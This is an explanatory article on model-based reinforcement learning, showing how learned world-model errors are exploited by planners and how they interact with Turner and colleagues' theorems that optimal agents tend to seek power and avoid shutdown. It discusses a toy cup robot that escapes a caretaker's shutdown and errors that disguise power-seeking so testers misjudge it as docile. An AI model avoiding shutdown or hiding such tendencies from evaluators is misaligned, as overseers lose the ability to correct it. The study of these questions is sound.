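# Learned world-model errors and power-seeking in planning agents

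## Markov decision processes, learned models and planners

In model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Researchers call the learned predictor a world model. These agents play video games, control simulated bodies and move real robot arms. The quality of their choices is limited by the accuracy of their predictions, and no learned model is accurate everywhere.

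If an office robot's world model wrongly predicts a large reward for spinning on the spot in a corridor, a planner that relies on this model will make the robot spin. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. With a perfect model, the same robot would therefore usually avoid being switched off, because that would leave it with no options. An actual robot has a reward function of the kind the theorems describe and a model with mistakes in it, so is its behaviour determined by the reward function or by the model's mistakes?

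### The decision problem

Theorists usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). A robot that collects cups illustrates all the parts. Each minute, the robot is in one of four *states* (corridor, kitchen, lounge or off) and takes one of three *actions* (go to the kitchen, go to the lounge or spin). The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier route. Every shift starts in the corridor, where a caretaker has a 50% chance each minute of switching off the robot if it stays there.

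| Current state | Go to kitchen | Go to lounge | Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | kitchen | lounge | off (½) or corridor (½) |
| Kitchen | kitchen | lounge | kitchen |
| Lounge | kitchen | lounge | lounge |
| Off | off | off | off |

The *reward function* attaches a number to each step. Here a minute that ends in the kitchen pays 1, a minute that ends in the lounge pays 0.4, and any other minute pays 0. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *return* adds them up with weights that shrink over time:

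return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staying in the lounge collects 4, and spinning in the corridor collects 0. Since transitions can be random, policies are usually judged by their expected return, or *value*, and an optimal policy has the highest value. From the corridor, the optimal policy goes to the kitchen.

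The 10 in that sum is 1/(1−γ), which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning with wrong models, calls the *effective horizon*. A steady reward that continues forever is worth as much as ten undiscounted steps of it at γ = 0.9, and as much as a hundred at γ = 0.99, though rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With a longer horizon, the robot has more future reward to lose by shutdown, and its planner has to rely on predictions about more distant steps.

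A real robot receives camera images, not a label such as "corridor", and the images don't show what is behind the robot. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore starts from a version of the MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest. The power-seeking theorems use the simpler version, in which the agent knows its state exactly.

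### Learning a model from a log

An engineer could program the doors and the caretaker's habits into the robot by hand. More often the robot has to learn them, and the raw material is a log of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, treat this as ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as input and the next state as output. For a problem as small as the office, counting will do:

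estimated probability of s′ after action a in state s = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n is the number of matching entries in the log. Twenty corridor spins with nine shutdowns give an estimate of 0.45, close to the true 0.5. Four spins with one shutdown give 0.25. With no spins in the log the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and at least it is then obvious that the model has nothing to offer.

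Counting doesn't work when states are images, because the table would need an impossible number of rows. Engineers instead fit a neural network, which often compresses each image into a short list of numbers (a *latent* state) and then predicts the next list. The network generalises from similar cases, so it makes a prediction for every state and action, including those missing from the log. That is its great advantage over the table, but unlike the table, it doesn't show where data is missing. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the transitions in the log. Transitions absent from the log add nothing to the training error, so the network can be badly wrong about them even when its measured accuracy is excellent. Testing on held-out entries doesn't help much, since they come from the same log and cover the same range of states and actions.

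Moerland and colleagues illustrate the point with a Gaussian process, a regression method that draws an uncertainty band around its predictions. When fitted to three points on a curve, it is clearly wrong in the stretch where it has no points, but with ten points it mostly matches the curve. The band widens where data are missing, though with three points it is also partly misplaced. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, reports that learned models still often generalize well enough beyond their data to the states that a somewhat different policy would visit. Finding out how far they generalize requires new data.

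Suppose the cup robot's log holds hundreds of trips to both rooms but no spins in the corridor. Its network also predicts rewards, and it happens to output 6 for spinning in the corridor. The true reward is 0, but the log contains no data that contradicts the prediction.

### Two ways to use the model

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, divides methods that learn a model into those that plan with it and those that use it to speed up training a policy.

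Planning at decision time resembles what a person does before putting a cup down on a crowded table, an example from *LaLa-World* (2026). The person pictures several movements, picks the one that ends best, and makes it. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) describes the loop for a robot arm. The planner runs each candidate sequence of actions through the model for a few steps, five in the main set-up, and scores the sequence by how close the predicted states come to a goal image. The arm executes the first actions of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

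In the simplest method, random shooting, the planner draws candidate action sequences from a fixed distribution. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, keeps the best-scoring fraction, shifts the distribution towards that fraction, and repeats. Programs that play board games more often search a tree of moves.

The cup robot has only 3⁵ = 243 possible five-minute sequences, so its planner can score them all. Five minutes in the kitchen score 4.1. Five minutes of spinning in the corridor score 10.7, because the model predicts a reward of 6 for each minute, which the planner discounts and weights by the chance that the robot is still on. The robot spins once and receives no reward. If the caretaker hasn't noticed, the planner searches again from the corridor, and unless someone has retrained the model, it still predicts 6 per minute of spinning. Replanning corrects a plan whose predicted states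 have drifted from the real ones, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the model, because each new search uses the same model.

The alternative is to train a policy inside the model. Training starts from a state, often one from the log. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for some number of steps. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make choices with high predicted returns more likely, and the whole cycle repeats many thousands of times. The finished policy acts without search. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, alternates between improving the model on real experience and improving the policy on simulated experience. Dreamer agents train the policy on latent states and use a second network to estimate long-run value. Janner recommends short simulated runs that branch off from real states, because each prediction becomes the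 model's next input and small errors compound.

Designs also differ in whether the model keeps receiving new data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts DayDreamer, which keeps updating its model as physical robots collect new experience, with Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. A robot like DayDreamer's would try the corridor spin, log a reward of 0 and have a chance to unlearn the 6, while a robot trained on a fixed log would have no such chance before deployment.

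According to *Physical AI*, search exposes the immediate choice of action to the model's errors, while training inside the model spreads them through the updates to the policy and its value estimates. If someone repaired the model, a robot that searches would head for the kitchen at its next decision, but a robot with a policy trained on the false 6 would go on spinning until someone retrained the policy too. Some systems combine the two approaches. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a learned policy to suggest moves and a search to refine them.

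Both procedures search for the behaviour with the highest return predicted by the model, and in that sense both are planners. Behaviour that does well in the model but badly in the environment, because the model predicts its results wrongly, is called *model exploitation*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also applies the term to any use of a learned model.

### Dynamics errors and reward errors

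The false 6 is a *reward error*. The model correctly predicts that a spin leaves the robot either in the corridor or off, and is wrong only about the reward. A *dynamics error* is a mistake about which states follow an action. Suppose the office also has a locked storeroom full of cups, where the robot would get a reward of 2 every minute if it could get in. If a model predicts that a spin in the corridor ends in the storeroom, it will give the spin a return of 20, against the kitchen's 10, even if it has every reward right. An onlooker would see the same pointless spinning in either case.

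The two errors have different effects when the robot's job changes. If the robot is reassigned to watering plants, it needs a new reward predictor, which may have faults of its own but is unlikely to repeat the false 6. The false route to the storeroom stays in the transition model and can mislead the robot in any job that gives it a reason to go there. The false route also changes which states are reachable from the corridor in the model, whereas a reward error does not. This difference matters for claims about power because POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues define, averages the best return an agent could achieve over many reward functions.

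The mathematics differs as well. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that a policy's value is linear in the rewards and nonlinear in the transition probabilities. The policy of spinning for as long as the robot stays on shows how. If the model predicts a reward x per spin and a probability p that the robot survives each minute in the corridor, the predicted value is

x / (1 − 0.9p)

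With x = 6 and p = 0.5, this is 10.9. Doubling x doubles it. Raising p to 0.9 instead nearly triples it, to 31.6, and a model that left out the caretaker (p = 1) would give 60. Probabilities must also sum to 1, whereas a reward can in principle take any size. If the rewards are right, a dynamics error can never raise the predicted return above the best available reward times the effective horizon, which in the office is 2 × 10 = 20. An error in the reward predictor has no such limit unless the designers impose one.

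The arm planner of Alrasheed and colleagues has no reward predictor, only a fixed formula for distance to the goal, so its prediction errors all concern states. The "value-equivalent" models that Janner describes are trained to match total reward, with no constraint on the states they predict along the way, so it can be hard to tell whether their errors concern states or rewards. A reward error is also different from a badly chosen reward function. If the designers had set a reward of 6 for spinning, the robot's model would be correct and the mistake would be in the reward function they chose.

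### Displace, disguise and imitate

*Power-seeking* means choosing actions that lead to states from which the agent could achieve more goals. Staying switched on is the standard example, because the cup robot cannot reach either room once it is off, whatever its reward function. Finding out how a model error affects this tendency requires comparing the robot with a second robot that has the same reward function and a correct model.

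An error *displaces* power-seeking when it leads the planner away from real power it would otherwise have sought. Because of the false 6, the robot stays in the corridor until the caretaker switches it off, while its twin goes to the kitchen and stays on.

An error *disguises* power-seeking when it hides a tendency that correcting the model would reveal. Testers might approve the robot as docile after watching it submit to the caretaker on a hundred shifts. A software update that fixed the reward predictor could then send the robot straight to the kitchen, out of the caretaker's reach.

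An error *imitates* power-seeking when it causes behaviour that only looks like power-seeking. If the robot were rewarded for being off, its twin would wait in the corridor for the caretaker, but a false 6 for spinning in the lounge would keep the robot itself out of the caretaker's reach all night.

A single error can both displace and disguise, as the false 6 does. It changes where the robot goes (displacement) and what the testers conclude from that (disguise). Testers who knew about the 6 would see the robot spinning in the same corridor but would have no reason to call it docile.

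## Why a planner selects the errors in its model

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the cup robot's planner compares ten plans that are all truly worth 0, and its model scores each one with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. Although no individual score is biased, the highest of the ten will nearly always be above 0, and the planner picks the plan with that score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where a firm that funds the project with the highest estimate should expect the project to fall short of that estimate.

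If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the size of the effect depends only on the number of plans. The chance that all n scores fall below a value v is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the chance that a single score does. The mean of that distribution is the average amount by which the model overrates the winner:

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
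|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The more plans a planner compares, the more it overrates the winning plan, though the overrating grows more slowly as plans are added. When the number of plans, N, is large, the overrating approaches σ√(2 log N), a formula that *Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies to planners with visual world models.

The general proof doesn't require normally distributed errors. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher than the best plan's. The gap between score and true value is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best plan. The best plan's score is unbiased, so its gap averages zero, and the winner's gap averages zero or more.

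An overrated plan can still be the right choice. In the example above, the planner loses nothing because every plan is worth 0. If three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, a planner with the same errors picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. The 2006 article gave this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced to a mistake in their simulation. If the plans are three units apart, the planner picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07 on average. The curse matters most when the differences in value between plans are small compared with the errors in their scores.

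An error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. *Search or Scoring?* notes that if a model overrates every plan by 5, their order stays the same. Plans that pass through the same states share some of their errors, so a thousand similar plans usually produce less overrating than the table shows.

The table also assumes that the model is equally unreliable about every plan, which is rarely true of a learned model. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0. Ninety of them keep to trips that the robot has often logged, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten involve things the robot has hardly ever done, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 0.25 among the ninety and about 1.5 among the ten. More than 99 times in 100, the planner will choose one of the ten,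 and it will be the one that the model overrates most.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the decision-maker pulls each score towards a prior estimate, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. If the true values of plans typically vary by about 1 around 0, a familiar plan that scores 1 might be adjusted to 0.99, while an unfamiliar plan that scores 1.5 is adjusted to 0.75 and is no longer the best option. This corrects the optimizer's curse in theory. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the decision-maker would get the probability distributions. This is hard for a planner because it would need to know how unreliable its model is about the plans for which it has the least data.

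### Noise and unfamiliar states

The optimizer's curse is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy measure to come apart from its target under optimisation. For a planner, the proxy is the predicted return and the target is the return that the environment actually pays. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens, and two of them apply directly to learned models. (The other two, causal and adversarial, concern interventions that break the link between proxy and target, and agents with goals of their own.)

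In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. If true values and errors are both normally distributed around 0 with the same spread, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and a plan that scores 6 is worth 3. These scores overstate the plans' value, but a higher-scoring plan is still better on average. The cup robot makes this kind of error when it estimates a 45% chance that the caretaker will switch it off and the true chance is 50%. A longer log would shrink the error.

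In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the target where the model has observations, but optimisation pushes the agent into states far from the data, where the proxy no longer tracks it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, so the mismatch grows with distance from that stretch. Or the world may behave differently outside the observed range. For example, a robot that has only driven slowly may predict its braking distance perfectly at low speeds but crash at a speed where its wheels lose their grip, and more slow driving wouldn't prevent this. The false reward of 6 for spinning in the corridor, which the robot's log never recorded, is another example of extremal Goodhart.

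*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal forms to interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the regressional form as the easiest to address, because Bayesian correction handles it, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. The two overlap in practice, and *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) interprets one set of failures with learned rewards as extremal and another set as the optimizer's curse.

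Even when the errors are pure noise, selecting harder on the proxy can make the outcome worse if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple case, in which the proxy is the sum of the target and an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top scores, so further selection there makes the outcome worse. Which case applies to a particular world model is an empirical question, but a few wildly wrong predictions in rarely visited states can be enough to produce a thick tail.

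*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the problem arises with any search method that concentrates its evaluations on errors that are rare in the training data. A planner that improves its plan by following a gradient faces an extra difficulty. Its predicted return is the true return plus an error, so the gradient it follows is the true gradient plus the gradient of the error. *CriticJEPA* (2026) observes that even a small error can vary sharply from one action to the next. Whether this makes gradient methods worse in practice is unsettled. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found cases in which longer planning raised the model's confidence and spoiled the plan, while *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that its gradient-based hybrid exploited the model more than sampling did.

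### Objective mismatch

Training often fails to remove the errors that matter most, and Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Fitting the model to the log and planning with it are two separate optimisation problems. The training problem doesn't include rewards, so an error on the way to the kitchen counts as much as an equally large error in a corner that no sensible plan visits. The true environment, meanwhile, is missing from the planning problem. Lambert and colleagues trace this arrangement to system identification, a branch of control engineering in which engineers design test runs to cover the whole range of states and collect as much data as they need. The data in a learning agent's log instead cluster around the routes it already takes.

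Lambert and colleagues compared accuracy with reward across 1,000 models of cart-pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running body. When they measured accuracy on expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more reward, but this trend disappeared when they used data from the whole state space. They then adjusted only the last layer of a good cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, using a search that lowered the controller's reward and penalised any loss of accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the model's likelihood score slightly improved. A model can therefore score well on a standard accuracy measure and still be bad for planning. The search was designed to find such a model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

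A theoretical bound makes the same point from another side. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite it in their survey of 46 papers on the problem:

|predicted return − true return| ≤ C√ε_model + 2C√ε_policy, with C = √2 · γR_max / (1−γ)²

Here ε_model is the model's average error on the routes in the log, ε_policy limits how far the new policy's action probabilities depart from those of the policy that produced the log, and R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. (Both ε terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.) If the model is perfectly accurate on the log, the first term is 0 but the second is unchanged. At γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, C is about 127, so a policy divergence of only 0.01 allows an error of 25. Returns in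 such a problem lie between −10 and 10, so they can't differ by more than 20 and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual error may be far smaller, but we can't establish that from accuracy on the log.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data near the best route. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route in advance. Among the remedies that Wei and colleagues survey, the most common is to train the model to get values right instead of states. Others correct for the shift away from the logged data, treat model and policy as one inference problem, or feed the planner's results back into the model's training. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) subtracts the part of the error that all actions share and uses the size of the remainder to bound a planner's losses. This is a sensible measure because an error shared by all actions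 doesn't affect which one the planner chooses.

### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

The points above explain why a planner tends to find errors in its model, but they don't show whether a wrong model must contain errors that the planner can exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses that question with a definition adapted from work on reward functions.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward function counts only the attic and the bedroom, it gives equal reward to some choices that the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two choices. If it counts only the attic, it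 ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the opposite of the owner's ranking.

The 2026 paper keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, T and T′. They are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is a policy's value under the model in the subscript. The false route to the storeroom causes such a reversal, because it puts spinning in the corridor above going to the kitchen. The false 6 is a reward error, so it falls under the definition of Skalse and colleagues instead.

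Theorem 1 of the paper applies when the set of available policies contains an open subset, which is roughly some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. If two value functions rank the available policies differently, and each ranks at least some policies above others, then they must rank some pair of them in opposite orders. Without an open subset, two rankings can differ without reversing any pair, as the cleaning robot shows, if one ties policies that the other separates.

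The argument uses the gradient of a value function, which points in the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the value fastest. Suppose that at some policy the true gradient is (3, 1) and the model's gradient is (1, 3). A small step in the direction (1, −1) then raises the true value at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 and lowers the predicted value at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so the policies before and after the step are a reversed pair. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

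The only exception is when the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. In a finite MDP, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients align throughout the open subset, they align at all policies. The two value functions then always rise and fall together, so they rank policies the same way, and the theorem has already excluded that case.

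The reversals can also occur among policies that a competent algorithm might produce. Corollary 2 extends the result to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best value, and to the set of all policies that, in each state, take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. In the near-optimal case, the margin limits how much the policies' predicted returns can differ. If two policies are both within 0.01 of the best predicted return, their predicted returns differ by at most 0.01, though their true values may be much further apart.

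Model errors can leave the ranking of policies unchanged when the policy set is small. In one of the paper's examples, every policy takes the same action with probability θ in each of three states, so the policies differ only in θ. Mixing 30% uniformly random transitions into the model makes nearly all its predictions wrong but doesn't change the ranking of these policies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a family of policies that varies only in θ contains no open subset of the full policy space.

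### Exploitation and reward hacking

Proposition 3 of the same paper shows that any reversal caused by a wrong transition model could also come from a wrong reward function. In a reversed pair, π is truly better but the model ranks π′ higher. The construction uses how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, with later visits discounted. The new reward for each state and action is this discounted count under π′ minus the count under π. It is higher for whatever π′ does more often, so it ranks π′ above π even with the correct dynamics. The construction reproduces the reversal of that one pair, but not necessarily the rest of the faulty model's ranking.

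The converse is false. In Counterexample 1, in every state, one reward function gives a reward of 1 for taking the first action and the other gives a reward of 1 for taking the second. A policy that always takes the first action and a policy that always takes the second are a hackable pair, but no transition model can reverse them because their returns don't depend on where the actions lead.

Reward functions and transition models also differ when the policy set is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, a second reward function exists that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing technical condition to their theorem.) Transition models have no such guarantee. The paper's Counterexample 2 has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every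 step whatever the transitions are, another earns 0 at every step, and the third's return always falls in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies the same way, so no exploitation occurs and an error in the model would be harmless. The paper leaves open which finite policy sets allow a second transition model that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair.

This gap matters in practice because many planners compare a finite list of candidates. The cup robot's planner scores 243 fixed sequences of actions, so Theorem 1 doesn't establish that its model ranks any two of them in the wrong order.

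Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It treats both kinds of reversal alike, although a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is much less worrying than the opposite, since optimisation is unlikely to find it. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further and call requiring an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. In their definition, a proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy achieves. For a planner, the test would be whether it does worse than the policy that produced the log, which is closer to what an engineer would want to know.

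### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also offers a more forgiving standard. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they reverse a pair of policies and each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the transition model, measured for each state and action as half the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur on any policy set as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

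H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a model error can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original version is so loose that it becomes empty at the large discount factors in common use, and they derived the tightest possible one. With h for the effective horizon, the largest distortion is

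B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. For the two models to rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the distortions of the policies' values must add up to more than 2ε. Each distortion is at most B, so such a reversal is impossible when B is no larger than ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a simple environment reaches it. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it enters a state where it receives no reward from then on. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of leading to that state at each step. If the model swaps the two actions' risks, a planner with an effective horizon of 11 chooses the risky action, predicts a return of 11 and receives 10 on average.

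In most environments the formula is very conservative. For example, the robot estimates a 0.45 probability that the caretaker will switch it off, when the true probability is 0.5. This error gives δ = 0.05 and a safe horizon of about 5.5 at ε = 1, well below the robot's effective horizon of 10. The guarantee therefore does not apply, but the robot would still go straight to the kitchen. The false route to the storeroom has δ = 1, because the model assigns all its probability to an outcome that never happens. The safe horizon at ε = 1 is then 2, even if every other prediction in the model is perfect.

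The formula is hard to apply because an engineer can measure average error on held-out data, but δ is the maximum error over all states and actions, including those missing from the log.

### What the exploitation theorems leave open

A reversed pair need not include the plan that the planner picks. Suppose the robot's log records four spins in the corridor, three of which ended in a shutdown. The model then predicts a 25% chance of surviving a spin instead of the true 50%. In the model, "spin once, then go to the kitchen" is worth 2.25, less than the 4 for staying in the lounge, but its true value is 4.5. This reversal makes the model exploitable. However, going straight to the kitchen is the best plan in both the model and the real office, with a value of 10, so the planner picks it and loses no value from the error.

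Theorem 1 also sets no minimum size for the reversal, and its proof works with arbitrarily small steps. It applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has full knowledge of the current state and every state is reachable. A storeroom that never opens breaks the last assumption, but the assumption would hold if the lock failed and let the robot in once in a million tries.

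For the question of power, the most important gap in the definitions is that they ignore where the exploiting policy leads. They refer only to values and rankings, so they treat all states alike, including "off". If the model wrongly predicts that a spin in the corridor ends in the storeroom, the robot spins there until the caretaker switches it off. If the model instead makes the same mistake about a spin in the lounge, it predicts a return of 18.4 for going to the lounge and spinning, still well above the kitchen's 10, so the robot spins in the lounge all night, out of the caretaker's reach. Both models have δ = 1 and reverse the true ranking.

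## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

In their power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment's transition probabilities and acts optimally, so it makes no errors. They keep those probabilities fixed, vary the reward function, and work out which states optimal policies tend to reach.

### Visit distributions

Their main example is a small graph in which every move has a certain result. With plain names in place of the paper's symbols, the possible moves are:

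| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | left hall, right hall, off |
| Left hall | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right hall | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| Off | off |

The left and right sides differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

A policy's *visit distribution* lists how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. Once the agent is off, every policy gives 10 visits to "off". A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. The dynamics therefore fix which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines only which of them is best.

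The theorems can ignore visit distributions that are never the only best choice. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 can't beat staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Alternating between L1 and L2 must be counted, because an agent that prefers L2 can't stay there.

### The POWER formula

The exact formula for POWER, which averages the best value the agent could achieve over a distribution of reward functions, is:

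POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of an optimal policy from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that is off receives only the reward for "off", which averages 1/2, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The higher of the two averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. The POWER of L1 is lower, about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because the agent can visit L2 only every other step.

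An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. Which states have higher POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the "off" state, then "off" has the highest POWER. To say that one state is more powerful than another in general, Turner and colleagues need a claim that doesn't depend on one chosen distribution.

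### What "most reward functions" means

If a reward function assigns 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 to every other state, the best action from the start is to go left. If we swap the rewards of the two sides, the best action is to go right. An *orbit* is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning the same numbers to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the opposite claim is. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which ties don't count.

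The margin in favour of going right can be small or zero. If a reward function gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, its orbit has eight members. Three of them make going right better, three make going left better, and two are ties. If it gives a reward of 1 in two states, the orbit has 28 members. At γ = 0.9, going right is better for 13 of them, going left is better for 11, and four are ties. Both results are consistent with the theorem that most reward functions favour going right.

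The theorems also give every reward function in an orbit the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, such as going left and going right. Suppose every visit distribution available after going left is also available after going right, once we relabel some states. Going right then tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't return to the start after going left. It also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking one of these two actions at the start. Both results hold at every discount factor.

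The proof is a counting argument. In the small graph, the relabelling swaps the two halls, swaps L1 with R1, and swaps L2 with R2. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way makes going right strictly better, because the right side offers everything that the left side did. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the reward functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. The agent can also stay in R2 for good, an option with no counterpart on the left, so in some orbits more reward functions favour right than left.

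The copy has to match step by step, so if the right hall were one step longer, going right would no longer offer a copy of the left side's visit distributions. Theorem 6.13 avoids this requirement because it applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as γ approaches 1. For these agents, only the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state matters. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

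Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent can stay for good. For most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in a different state if one is available. The agent therefore tends not to settle in an ordinary spot in a room, though it might still pass through. It can't leave the "off" state once it enters, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid that state altogether. In the Pac-Man example, a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, while thousands of long-run outcomes are available in the other directions, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

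In both the cup robot example and the small graph, an optimal agent avoids shutdown for most reward functions but shuts itself down for many others. The cup robot can end up in the kitchen, in the lounge or off. Of the twelve ways to assign its rewards of 1, 0.4, 0 and 0 to the four states of the office, four make it best to end up off. In the small graph, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, "off" gives the highest average reward for about 24% of reward functions.

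Turner and colleagues proved the shutdown result only for average reward. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left proving the same for optimal actions to future work. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

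### When seeking POWER is a detour

Defining power as the ability to achieve goals does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. An appendix to the same paper gives a counterexample in which an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though it leads to the state with less POWER.

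The northern state has more POWER than the northeastern state because every long-run outcome worth choosing from the northeastern state is also available from the northern one, along with at least one more. For most reward functions, however, going north is a detour, so they do not favour it. POWER can still be higher there because it is an average, in which large gains under a few reward functions can outweigh small losses under many, while the share of reward functions that favour an action does not depend on the size of the gains.

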